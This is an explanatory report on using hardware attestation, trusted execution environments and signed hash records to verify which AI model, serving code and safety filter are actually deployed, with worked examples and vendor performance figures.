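# Hardware attestation as an input to approving AI deployments

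## Why an AI deployment decision might use evidence from hardware

Hardware attestation lets a computer give a remote party evidence of what software it has loaded. A chip uses a built-in key to sign a short report on the machine's firmware, code and data. The remote party checks the signature and compares the report with a list of what should be there. Engineers first developed the method for ordinary computers and cloud servers. Chipmakers have since built similar protections into the processors that run large AI models, and researchers now propose using attestation as one input when deciding whether to approve an AI system for use.

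The proposal addresses a gap in how outsiders test AI models. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the "final checkpoint", the finished version of the model, through an API, so METR's programs sent prompts to OpenAI's servers and received text back. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Nothing suggests that OpenAI later served a different model, but testers and later users with this kind of access see only the replies. Ammann and Dalrymple point out in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that such an evaluation does not give high confidence that the result came from the model in question, or that nobody changed the model afterwards.

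Even without fraud, the model that was tested may not be the one people think was tested. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first assumed that the ranked model was the one Meta had released, then corrected himself because Meta's announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version". LMArena later said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with* (2025). More recently, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that when a safety filter flagged a prompt to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps sent it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch in a separate log that testers had to search to find out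 which model had answered. Both companies left some record of the difference, but a company that wanted to hide one would not.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a hidden model swap from the replies alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy of the same model, but the classifiers did no better than chance (48.7 to 51.7 percent accuracy). Later methods do better. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test for catching providers who swap one answer in ten. In 13 of 16 settings, it catches them at least 69 percent of the time, with false alarms in at most 6.9 percent of trials against honest providers. *AgentProv* (2026) compares a model's choices of software tools with those of a trusted reference, and its test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tried. However, these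 tests need a reference for comparison, which only the developer can supply for an unreleased model. A provider who recognizes a test prompt can also send it to the right model and everything else to the cheaper one.

Cryptographic proof is a stricter check than hardware attestation, but it takes far more computing time. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic and industry partners, attaches to each reply a cryptographic proof that one specific model produced it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Hardware protection adds much less overhead. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one protected Nvidia GPU, throughput fell by about 15 percent with a single request and by under 3 percent with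 64 at once. A test of one small model on one GPU is weak evidence of the overhead on a cluster, but the large gap between the two methods is the main practical reason to consider hardware evidence.

### Who takes part in a deployment decision

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as deploying an AI system when it makes the system available for direct, economically relevant use, by outsiders or by its own staff. A deployment decision is the decision to permit, limit or refuse that use. Such decisions include whether to launch a system publicly, replace one version with another, or install a model on a customer's own servers.

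The developer trains the model and usually proposes the deployment. It wants others to believe its safety claims without having to reveal its methods or hand over the model. When the model runs on someone else's machines, the developer also wants to know that those machines will not leak it. The outside evaluator tests the model and has to know that its findings apply to what people will use. Testing alone cannot show this. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) observes that red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, probe for known threats and cannot establish that the served model is the right one.

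Customers want the model they are paying for, and often want to keep their data from the provider. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* gives the example of an enterprise that wants an AI agent to answer questions about sensitive internal records. The enterprise would rather keep the records on its own machines, but the provider will let the model run there only inside an approved serving application. Both therefore need evidence about the computer that will run the model before the agent answers any questions.

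Developers and customers commonly both rent machines from a cloud operator. The operator wants to show that it has neither read nor altered what runs on them, and it has to know which machines are genuine and correctly set up. A regulator may need to know something narrower, such as whether a provider serves only approved models. Anthropic lists this as a use for FlashProve, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds claims about safeguards: that a filter against a certain misuse was in place, or that automated oversight was running while the model worked.

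Ammann and Dalrymple compare the situation with the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers held back because they didn't know how worn a car was, though sellers did. The comparison is useful partly because it also shows the limits of such evidence. An odometer shows a car's mileage, but a mechanic still has to check the brakes.

### The parts of a hardware report

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. A formula that estimates a flat's rent by multiplying its floor area by 20 has one weight, 20. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion. For most purposes, identifying which model is running means identifying which weights the machine has loaded and the code used with them.

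A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. A file of weights that fills several disks also yields 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same model by comparing hashes, without showing each other the weights. When a machine records the hash of a component before using it, that hash is called a *measurement*.

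Anyone can write down a hash, so readers need to know who vouches for it. A *digital signature* ties a message to a key. The signer keeps one half of a key pair private and publishes the other half, which anyone can use to check the signature. If an evaluator signs the message "the model we tested has the hash 2cf24dba...", a reader can confirm that the message came from the holder of the evaluator's key and hasn't changed since it was signed. The signature doesn't prove that the evaluator tested the model well, or at all.

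A *certificate chain* also helps the reader establish whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain party. A bank's website, for example, has a certificate signed by a certificate company, whose own certificate is signed by an authority that the browser's maker accepts. Chips follow the same pattern. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) describes a processor that signs its measurements with keys that a checker can trace back to the chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia.

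Every chain of checks ends at a *root of trust*, a key or component that everyone assumes is trustworthy because nothing further back can verify it. For the bank's website, it is the authority's key inside the browser. For an attesting chip, it is typically the maker's top-level key together with the secret stored in the chip. If either of these is compromised, every later check can still pass without proving anything.

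The last part is the *trusted execution environment* (TEE), where the protected work happens. The hardware isolates this area from the rest of the machine, so that data in it stays encrypted except on the chip. If a clinic runs patient notes through a model inside a TEE on a rented server, an administrator who copies the server's memory should get only encrypted data. Bursell, who directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes TEEs, explains that isolation is not enough. The clinic uses a TEE because it does not trust the host, so it needs evidence from the chip, not just the host's word, that the TEE is there.

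With these parts, an evaluator can connect a test to a deployment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines a method in which TEEs hash the weights and the code that runs them, once during the evaluation and again at deployment, and someone compares the hashes. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the test itself also runs inside the TEE, which publishes signed results. Users later receive signed evidence that they are talking to the audited model. The first paper rated hash matching as very close to production use in mid-2025, but left open whether TEEs on existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

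This hardware predates its use for AI. The trusted platform module, a small security chip that became common in business computers during the 2000s, stores measurements of the software a computer loads as it starts and can sign them. Its current version is an international standard. TEEs then moved protection into the main processor. Intel's Software Guard Extensions isolated parts of a program, while AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions covered whole virtual machines, the units in which cloud companies rent out computing. But AI work runs mostly on accelerators, and data sent to them lost the processor's protection until Nvidia added TEEs to its Hopper GPUs and later to Blackwell. IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) reports that AMD and Google claim Google's TPU 8tx, which uses AMD host processors, is the first cloud system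 built on Google's own AI chips to offer such protection.

### Three things called attestation

Bursell remarks that people in computing use the word "attestation" loosely, and in AI governance it has at least three meanings. The oldest is a manager's signed declaration. Brundage and colleagues use the word at both ends of a scale meant to distinguish weak assurance from strong. In their lightest audits, the auditor receives "attestations about training processes" from the company and takes its formal statements largely at face value. Their most demanding audits, which they think might become feasible in late 2027 if investment begins soon, use "hardware attestation". RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also uses the word in more than one sense, referring both to attested hardware environments and to attestations that document approved uses of a model and support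 annual reviews.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a hypothetical public agency that scores grant applications with an AI model. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and puts the list in a public log so that it cannot secretly change the policy later. This signed record shows what the agency approved, but it would look the same if the agency's computers ran a different model.

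The same design uses a hardware report to close that gap. The processor measures what it has loaded and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, and a verifier independent of the agency compares the measurements with the public list. A dishonest or badly informed manager can make a false declaration, and anyone with access to the organization's signing key can produce a false software record. Forging a hardware report requires defeating the chip or obtaining its keys, which is harder but not impossible. From here on, "attestation" alone means the hardware report.

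### Proof, weight and power

*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the trusted platform module, acknowledges that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit. If the hash in an attestation report matches the hash of a tested model, the model in service is the one that was tested, but the approver still has to judge whether the test was good enough.

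Trusted Computing Group notes that a verifier does nothing for security if it only files attestation reports that nobody reads; it needs some privilege to grant or withhold. A strict system can withhold the key that decrypts the model's weights until the check passes, so a failed check stops the deployment. Under a less strict rule, several parties would decide together, using the report alongside the judgements of an evaluator and a regulator.

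Either rule may give power to a party that the public doesn't expect to hold it. Cai and colleagues observe that TEEs shift trust from the provider's honest operation to the hardware manufacturer's integrity. If deployment requires a valid report, a manufacturer could block a system that every other party had approved by no longer vouching for its chip. A verification service could also block the system by changing its list of accepted software, or let through one that the other parties would have refused. Cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, so a single firm may own the machine, vouch for its key and check its report.

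## How a machine's report is produced and checked

Owning a machine, vouching for its key and checking its report are separate jobs, even when one firm does all three. Each comes in at a different point between the machine powering on and someone accepting or rejecting its report. Suppose a clinic has rented a server to run patient notes through a model, and wants to check the server before sending any.

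### Measuring each component before it runs

A server starts in stages. Code in the processor's read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, which prepares the memory and attached devices. The firmware then loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system's kernel. Applications, including the program that serves the model, start last. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Z, 2026) describes how a *measured boot* adds a hash of each stage to a register, a small storage location on the chip.

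Each boot stage hashes the next one before handing over control, because software that is already running can falsify reports about itself. If someone has planted a malicious bootloader, the firmware records its hash before the bootloader runs. The bootloader must also have no way to alter that record afterwards, according to *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023.

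A register can meet this condition because software cannot write a value of its choice into it. Software can only *extend* the register, which changes the value by a fixed rule:

`new value = hash(old value joined to measurement)`

The firmware company 3mdeb (2020) notes in a guide to checking such records that extending and resetting are the only ways to change the register. One register can therefore cover any number of components without growing.

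An example with small numbers shows how the rule works. Suppose each measurement is a two-digit number and the "hash" is the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00, and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 12, 45 and 78. Joining 00 and 12 gives 0012, with remainder 12, which becomes the register's new value. Joining 12 and 45 gives 1245, with remainder 81. Joining 81 and 78 gives 8178, with remainder 30, so a checker who knows the three components expects the register to hold 30.

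| What the machine loads | Measurements in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| The expected components | 12, 45, 78 | 12, 81, 30 |
| An altered bootloader | 12, 46, 78 | 12, 82, 33 |
| The expected components, with the last two swapped | 12, 78, 45 | 12, 17, 96 |

The checker detects both changes. Recording the load order is useful because a security program that loads after the software it should guard may start too late to protect it.

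The toy hash is easy to cheat. After the altered bootloader leaves the register at 33, an attacker can return it to 30 by loading one more component with the measurement 28. With a real hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a component that does this. *Platform Configuration Registers*, by Arthur and Challener, explains that the calculation runs one way, so nobody can remove a measurement.

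A wrong final value doesn't show which component was wrong, so machines usually also keep a log of the individual measurements. The checker applies the same rule to the log and accepts it only if the result matches the register. The log needs no special protection, since a false entry would change the result.

The registers differ between technologies. For Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists one register for the machine's initial contents and four that software can extend at runtime. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a trusted platform module (TPM), an older security chip, relies on another component to supply its measurements, so its report is only as reliable as the software that supplied them. With either technology, the report covers the software around an AI model but not the model itself, unless some stage hashes the weights and extends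 a register with the result.

### The nonce and the signature

The chip signs the register values with its key, producing a *quote*. A genuine quote may still be out of date. A dishonest operator could save a quote on Monday while the server runs the approved software, load different software on Tuesday, and send Monday's quote again.

To prevent this, the verifier first sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has not used before. The chip includes the nonce in the data it signs. Monday's quote contains Monday's nonce, so the verifier rejects it on Tuesday.

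A correct nonce proves that the chip signed the quote after the verifier chose the number. The measurements in the quote may be older, because a server that started three weeks ago will sign the values it recorded then. The machine's state can also change just after it signs. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) gives the example of an update service that changes the software once the evidence has gone out. The evidence is then stale until the machine measures again. Measuring more often shortens the gap but takes computing time.

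RFC 9334 allows two other methods. The machine can sign the time, but this needs a clock that the verifier trusts, and many TEEs have access only to a clock outside the protected area. Alternatively, a separate service can regularly send many machines a new identifier to include in their evidence. Verifiers then don't have to track a nonce for every request, but they all depend on that service.

### From a quote to a result

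The verifier first follows the certificate chain from the signing key back to the chip's maker. The maker's certificate for the key is an endorsement. Endorsements can also cover facts that the registers don't show, such as that the factory permanently disabled a debugging mode. The read-only code that starts the sequence also needs an endorsement because it is a root of trust.

Next, the verifier compares the measurements with its reference values. The simplest rule requires an exact match for each value. A verifier can also accept any version on an approved list, or any security-patch number above a minimum. It then signs a result, which may be a plain pass or fail or may include details about the machine.

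The relying party applies its own rules to that result. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that uses attestation to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The clinic may likewise want to know that a report comes from the server it rented, and an endorsement shared by every chip of that make won't show this.

RFC 9334 names the roles in this process and leaves open who fills them:

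| Role | What it does | Who can fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester (the attesting device) | Collects measurements and signs the evidence | A server, a GPU, a phone or a protected virtual machine |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device and its key | Usually the manufacturer, though an owner can run an endorser for its own machines |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that accepted components should produce | Usually the manufacturer, or the developer of the software |
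| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A chipmaker's service, a cloud operator, an independent company or the customer's own software |
| Verifier owner | Sets the verifier's rules | The administrator of the verifier |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A customer's system, or a server that releases decryption keys |
| Relying party owner | Sets the rules for acting on the result | The administrator of that system, such as the clinic's security staff |

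One organization can hold several of these roles. A chipmaker often endorses its chips, publishes the reference values for its firmware and runs a verifier.

### Two routes to the relying party

In the *passport model*, the device sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, often called a token. It then shows the token to any relying party that asks for it. In the *background-check model*, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which sends it to a verifier to check.

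Under the passport model, a relying party sees only the verifier's token, so it doesn't need to understand the evidence formats of different chipmakers. Under the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence, which can reveal a good deal about the machine. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that the passport model suits a device that deals with many relying parties in a short time, and the background-check model suits a long session with one relying party.

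Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service that uses both routes, depending on whether a deployment has Intel or AMD processors. The service runs Cohere's language models for businesses in protected virtual machines. On its own side, each customer runs Cohere's proxy, a small program that checks the deployment and encrypts every request before sending it.

On Intel machines, the deployment gets a token from Intel Trust Authority, a verification service that Intel operates, and presents it to the customer's proxy. The service sends a challenge, checks the evidence from the processor and the GPU, and issues the token if the measurements match the registered policy. The proxy checks Intel's signature on the token and confirms which policy Intel applied. Tokens last only a few minutes, so the deployment has to keep renewing them, and a long outage at Intel would presumably leave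 it without a valid one.

On AMD machines, the proxy uses the background-check model. It sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks the processor's part itself against AMD's certificate chain. The verifier and the relying party are therefore the same program on the customer's machine, an arrangement RFC 9334 describes. For the GPU, the proxy instead asks NVIDIA's verification service to compare the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. On this route, AMD certifies its processors but doesn't evaluate individual reports, while NVIDIA does both for its GPUs.

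Both routes check against policies that Cohere publishes as signed releases. Each policy contains the measurements that one version of the software should produce. A match shows that the deployment runs the published version. Cohere has open-sourced the code so that others can rebuild the software and compare the measurements. A customer who neither does this nor relies on someone who has must still trust Cohere about what the published version does.

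On request, Intel also gives customers evidence that the verification service programs that issued a token were running unmodified inside Intel's own TEEs. This evidence would help expose a rogue employee or an intruder in the service, but it is of little use to a customer who distrusts Intel's hardware.

The service also has to tie the report to the connection. Otherwise the host's operator could forward a genuine report from a protected machine while reading the customer's requests on a different one. To prevent this, the protected machine creates an encryption key pair and places the public key in the signed evidence. The proxy encrypts its requests with that key, so only the machine that produced the report can decrypt them.

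### Joint evidence from the processor and the GPU

The clinic needs reports from both the processor and the GPUs, which do most of the computation. The processor's report can show that the right virtual machine started, but it doesn't cover the GPUs, so it might look the same if a GPU's firmware had been altered or its protection turned off. A GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, but not the program that sends work to the GPU.

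RFC 9334 calls a machine of this kind a composite device and gives the example of a large network router with many slots. Every slot produces evidence, but only the main slot can reach the verifier, so it gathers the evidence from the others and sends it on with a description of how the parts fit together. Without that description, the verifier could mistake genuine reports from two different machines for reports from one. In an AI server, the protected virtual machine can gather the evidence. Z describes how the virtual machine fetches the GPU's report and bundles it with its own, and how the processor and GPU can encrypt the data passing between them.

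NVIDIA has published an outline of its own chain for its Blackwell GPUs:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the GPU, where software, firmware and the host system cannot read it.
2. When the server starts, it combines the GPU's signed report with measurements from the processor's TEE, which can be Intel's or AMD's.
3. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service compares the bundle with a manifest of known-good values.
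4. If the check passes, the protected virtual machine can receive secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time check at start-up, which adds no delay to later requests. Cohere's proxy checks again in every session. If a server runs for months, a single check at start-up provides no evidence about its state after that.

The encryption slows the work down, and NVIDIA has published its own measurements of the effect. It ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX, first with protection off and then with it on. The tests covered 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, each with an input of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and an output of 1,024 tokens.

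| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, shorter input | Throughput lost, longer input |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Across all settings, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, and the typical time to produce each token rose by 0.9 to 8.1 percent. NVIDIA's headline figure of up to 98 percent of unprotected performance therefore describes the better settings. NVIDIA also lists the wait before the first token among its measurements but omits it from its results table. Users notice this wait, and it could matter most for services that read long documents.

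NVIDIA attributes much of the overhead to the extra time it takes to send each piece of work to the GPU, which matters most for small pieces. That would suggest a smaller loss under heavier load, as Cai and colleagues found with a small model on one GPU. For shorter inputs, however, the loss grew until 128 requests and then shrank. These are the vendor's figures for one model on one type of server, and an operator with a different model or workload would need to run its own test.

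### Testing whether the checks catch a false report

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested several of these checks in a small experiment aimed at connecting a machine's report to a log of an AI agent's actions. Such a log can show who authorized an action and what resulted. Like the grant agency's signed list, though, it can't show which model ran, because the operator's own software writes it.

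Sokolov used a program that imitates a TPM on a single workstation. A simulated start-up extended four registers, the last of them with a short digest that stood in for the model. He then wrote an invented record of an agent's action, hashed its outcome together with a fresh nonce, and included the hash in the quote. The signature therefore covered the state of the machine, the time of the request and the outcome of the action. He ran four cases:

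| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good state and a fresh nonce | Attested | The signature is valid and the registers match the reference values |
| A different model digest | Contested | The signature is valid, but the registers don't match |
| The first quote, replayed against a new nonce | Expired | The nonce is wrong |
| A forged outcome presented with the first quote | Rejected | The outcome doesn't match the signed data |

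The results follow almost directly from the design, since a changed digest has to produce a different register value. The experiment is more useful for showing that a reviewer can tell the failures apart. An expired quote may only mean that the verifier should request a new one. A contested quote means that valid evidence from the machine contradicts its operator's claim, even if the agent's log looks in order.

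Sokolov also considers models that pick their words partly at random. The quote still ties one outcome to one machine state, but an outsider can't confirm this by running the model again, because the second run may give a different answer. Making the run repeatable would also require recording the settings and the state of the random-number generator. Even then, the outsider would need the same numerical software, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals.

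He gives five caveats about the experiment. The TPM was emulated, so it could demonstrate the procedure but provided no hardware guarantee. The verifier was a minimal stand-in that checked signatures, nonces and register values but not a manufacturer's endorsement, so the experiment didn't test the step that establishes whether a chip is genuine. The agent's record was artificial. His verdicts match the result formats now in draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, but that match is provisional until someone tests it with a full verifier. He also tried only one version of each failure. The expired case was a replayed quote, not a lapsed certificate or endorsement, and the "changed model" was a different short digest, since the experiment never hashed a real model file.

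## What can be proved about an AI system before it is deployed

Sokolov's experiment used a short digest in place of the model. A real machine has to hash a file of many gigabytes, and an approver has to know which claims the hash supports. A developer seeking approval might want to prove four things. The easiest to prove is that a machine has loaded certain weights and serving code. It is harder to prove that a certain test gave a certain result on those weights, or that a named safety filter ran before a response. The hardest claim to prove is that the model came from the data and code its developer describes.

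### Loading these weights and this code

A measured boot covers the software that starts the machine. To cover the model too, the serving program hashes the weights as it reads them into protected memory and adds the hash to the data that the chip signs. The signature shows the approver that a program with a known hash produced the report, and anyone who reads that program's code can see that it reports the hash of whatever file it loads. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* similarly describes an attestation as certifying that "something came from software with a certain hash".

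The program has to hash the file in the same read that loads it, because the operator controls the disk and could otherwise swap the file between the check and the load.

A model's answers depend on more than its weights. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a design for attesting work on large language models, also hashes the tokenizer, a separate file that splits text into the pieces the model processes. It includes the GPU's own report and can sign hashes of a prompt and its response. For a chat, it adds the earlier conversation, because the reply also depends on that.

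The paper reports timings from a server with Intel TDX and one Nvidia H100 GPU. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 15-gigabyte model, answering a single question took 14.5 seconds without the measurements and 43.3 seconds with them. Nearly all the extra time went on hashing. Hashing took about as long in a session of 50 questions, so the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds, or 13 percent. (The paper gives 11 percent because it divides by the longer time.) The added time is negligible for a server that loads its weights once and then runs for weeks.

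The three models in the test took roughly two seconds per gigabyte to hash. At that rate, a model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take about 25 minutes unless the operator hashed parts of the file in parallel. These figures exclude the time added by the TEE itself, because the comparison runs also took place inside TDX. The slowdown that NVIDIA measured is additional.

An operator can sign every response without requesting a new hardware report each time. Asokan's slides describe a method in which the trusted execution environment (TEE) creates a signing key at start-up, attests that key once and then uses it to sign each result. On small classifiers, signing with the attested key added 0.17 to 1.17 percent to the running time, compared with 39 to 3,955 percent for a full report on every prediction.

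This first claim still rests on several assumptions. The chip must be sound and its keys secret, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and most information leaks from their analysis. Someone must also have read the serving code. Asokan concedes that the guarantees become uncertain if an attacker exploits a fault in the program while it runs, because the report describes the software as it was when loaded. The prototype also used one GPU and assumed the weights fit in its memory. The largest models run across many GPUs, each of which would need its own report.

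### Getting a test result without sharing the model or the test

Developers risk losing control of their model weights if they send them to an auditor, while an auditor who sends test questions to the developer instead risks having them used in the next round of training. At a workshop in August 2024, hardware and policy researchers discussed using chips to let auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report the discussion in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* and list resistance to tampering among the open problems.

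*Attestable Audits*, from the University of Cambridge, sets out a protocol for such a test:

1. The auditor agrees the test code and questions with a regulator.
2. A TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report.
3. The developer checks the report and encrypts the weights with a key that only this TEE can recover. The auditor does the same with the test.
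4. The TEE decrypts and hashes both. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps the test code and the model from interfering with the measuring software.
5. The TEE releases one overall score, signs it together with the hashes of the weights and the test, and shuts down.
6. The signed record goes into a public log.

The developer and the auditor both learn the score, but the developer doesn't see the questions and the auditor doesn't see the weights. Because the test program outputs only a single score, it can leak little information about the weights, even if it was written to do so. Both sides can inspect and rebuild the software image, so neither has to trust the other's account of what the software does.

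Later, a serving TEE downloads the record from the log and runs only weights whose hash matches it. Each user receives a signed statement linking the model, audit score, prompt and reply, so someone who gets a harmful answer can show the regulator which audited model produced it.

The published protocol leaves out replay protection and the replacement of old keys. In the audit pseudocode, the signature covers only the two hashes, but according to the text it also covers the score. A working system has to include the score in the signed data, or someone could attach a better score to a genuine record.

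For the prototype, the Cambridge group ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Nitro Enclaves, the TEE that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers on its cloud machines. It had no GPU and little memory, so they compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum asks for summaries of articles, and ToxicChat contains user messages, some of them attempts to provoke toxic replies. They then repeated the tests on two ordinary machines and on a GPU with uncompressed weights.

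| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Running in the enclave cost roughly twice as much as running on an ordinary CPU, but most of the expense came from having no GPU. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times for the prototype, but that is the ratio for the ordinary four-core machine. A test that produced a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with under an hour and a half and $1.20 on the GPU.

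That cost largely reflects the hardware the group chose. They expected a version with a protected GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU use, but later measurements look better. When Chantasantitam and colleagues ran MMLU on the same model family with their protected H100, attestation lengthened the run from 7.7 to 7.9 minutes. When the test data was on disk and the system had to check each record as it read it, attestation lengthened the run from 7.8 to 8.8 minutes. The runs with and without attestation again both took place inside a TEE. In their design, however, the developer's host machine saves the test data to disk, so an auditor with secret questions would still need the encryption steps from the Cambridge protocol.

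The signature proves that the score came from this test and these weights, but it doesn't make the score more precise or ensure that the questions are good. The first three columns of the table come from the same compressed model, whose MMLU score ranged from 48.6 to 52.6 percent because its output is partly random. With 500 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about two percentage points.

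The participants also have to trust AWS, which supplies both the hardware protection and the machine. They could repeat the audit on TEEs from several makers, so that anyone could rely on the result from the TEE they trust. But each repetition puts the weights and the questions inside another maker's hardware, and one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

### Matching the tested model to the served one

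An approver needs to know that users will get the same model that scored well. Suppose a developer wants to serve its model to the clinic from the rented server and brings the approver two signed records. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Signed by | Weights | Other signed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The auditing TEE | 7f3a | Test 90bd, score 94 out of 100 |
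| Serving | The clinic's rented server | 7f3a | Serving code c41e |

The approver checks both signatures, confirms with the auditor that 90bd is the agreed test, and looks up c41e in the list of accepted software releases. The approver then compares the weights in the two records, and they match. This comparison is needed because two genuine records could describe different models.

Now suppose that the developer finds a cheaper GPU with less memory. After the test, it compresses the model from 16 bits per weight to 4 and loads the smaller file on the server. The serving record now reads:

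| Record | Signed by | Weights | Other signed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, after compression | The clinic's rented server | 2b08 | Serving code c41e |

The signature is valid, the server is healthy and nobody has lied. But the hashes 2b08 and 7f3a don't match, so the score of 94 belongs to a different file. The approver can't tell from the hashes how much the files differ, because changing one weight alters the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model. Saving the same weights in another file format would change it too.

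The developer can fix this by having the auditor test 2b08. Alternatively, it can compress the model inside a TEE that signs a third record:

| Record | Input weights | Tool | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 7f3a | 55d1 | 2b08 |

The three records now form a chain showing that the auditor tested 7f3a, an accepted tool turned 7f3a into 2b08, and the server loaded 2b08. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that producing the compression record for Llama-3.1-8B lengthened the compression from 774 to 813 seconds, about 5 percent.

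The chain shows where 2b08 came from, and the approver still has to decide whether the old score applies to it. *Attestable Audits* uses the same kind of record in the opposite direction, with the auditor testing the compressed model and the developer serving the full one. The record is meant to persuade others that the test is a valid approximation. The paper's results only partly support that claim. The compressed model gave toxic replies to 12 of 500 prompts, against 13 for the full model on the GPU, but it answered fewer MMLU questions correctly and wrote worse summaries. Other settings differed between those runs, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

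Rerunning a short automated test is the better choice. On the protected H100, an MMLU run took less time than the compression. If the original test took human experts several weeks, the approver has more reason to consider the chain.

Matching weights can also mislead, because a developer can change how the model behaves without altering 7f3a. It can load a small extra file, called an adapter, alongside the weights, or change the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The comparison is reliable only if the serving record covers everything that affects the answers and the auditor ran the test with the same setup.

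### Running a named safety filter

Some approvals depend on software around the model, such as a filter that a developer promises will screen every reply for dangerous content. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for users to check such a promise for an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans steps and uses software tools.

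The filter, or guardrail, is open source, while the developer's agent stays private. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and controls what goes in and out of the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper before loading the agent, so the measurement doesn't include the agent. When a user asks for proof, the TEE signs the wrapper's hash and a hash of the prompt and response. The user builds the wrapper from its public code, computes its hash and compares it with the signed hash. A match shows that the response came from a program that applies the guardrail.

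Before deployment, an approver can check that the program on the machine is the accepted wrapper. There are no responses to check until the service is running, when the approver can ask for signed ones.

The prototype put agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in an AWS enclave. It used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki looks up factual claims on the web. Average times rose by a quarter to more than a third:

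| Step | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Reply to a ToxicChat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
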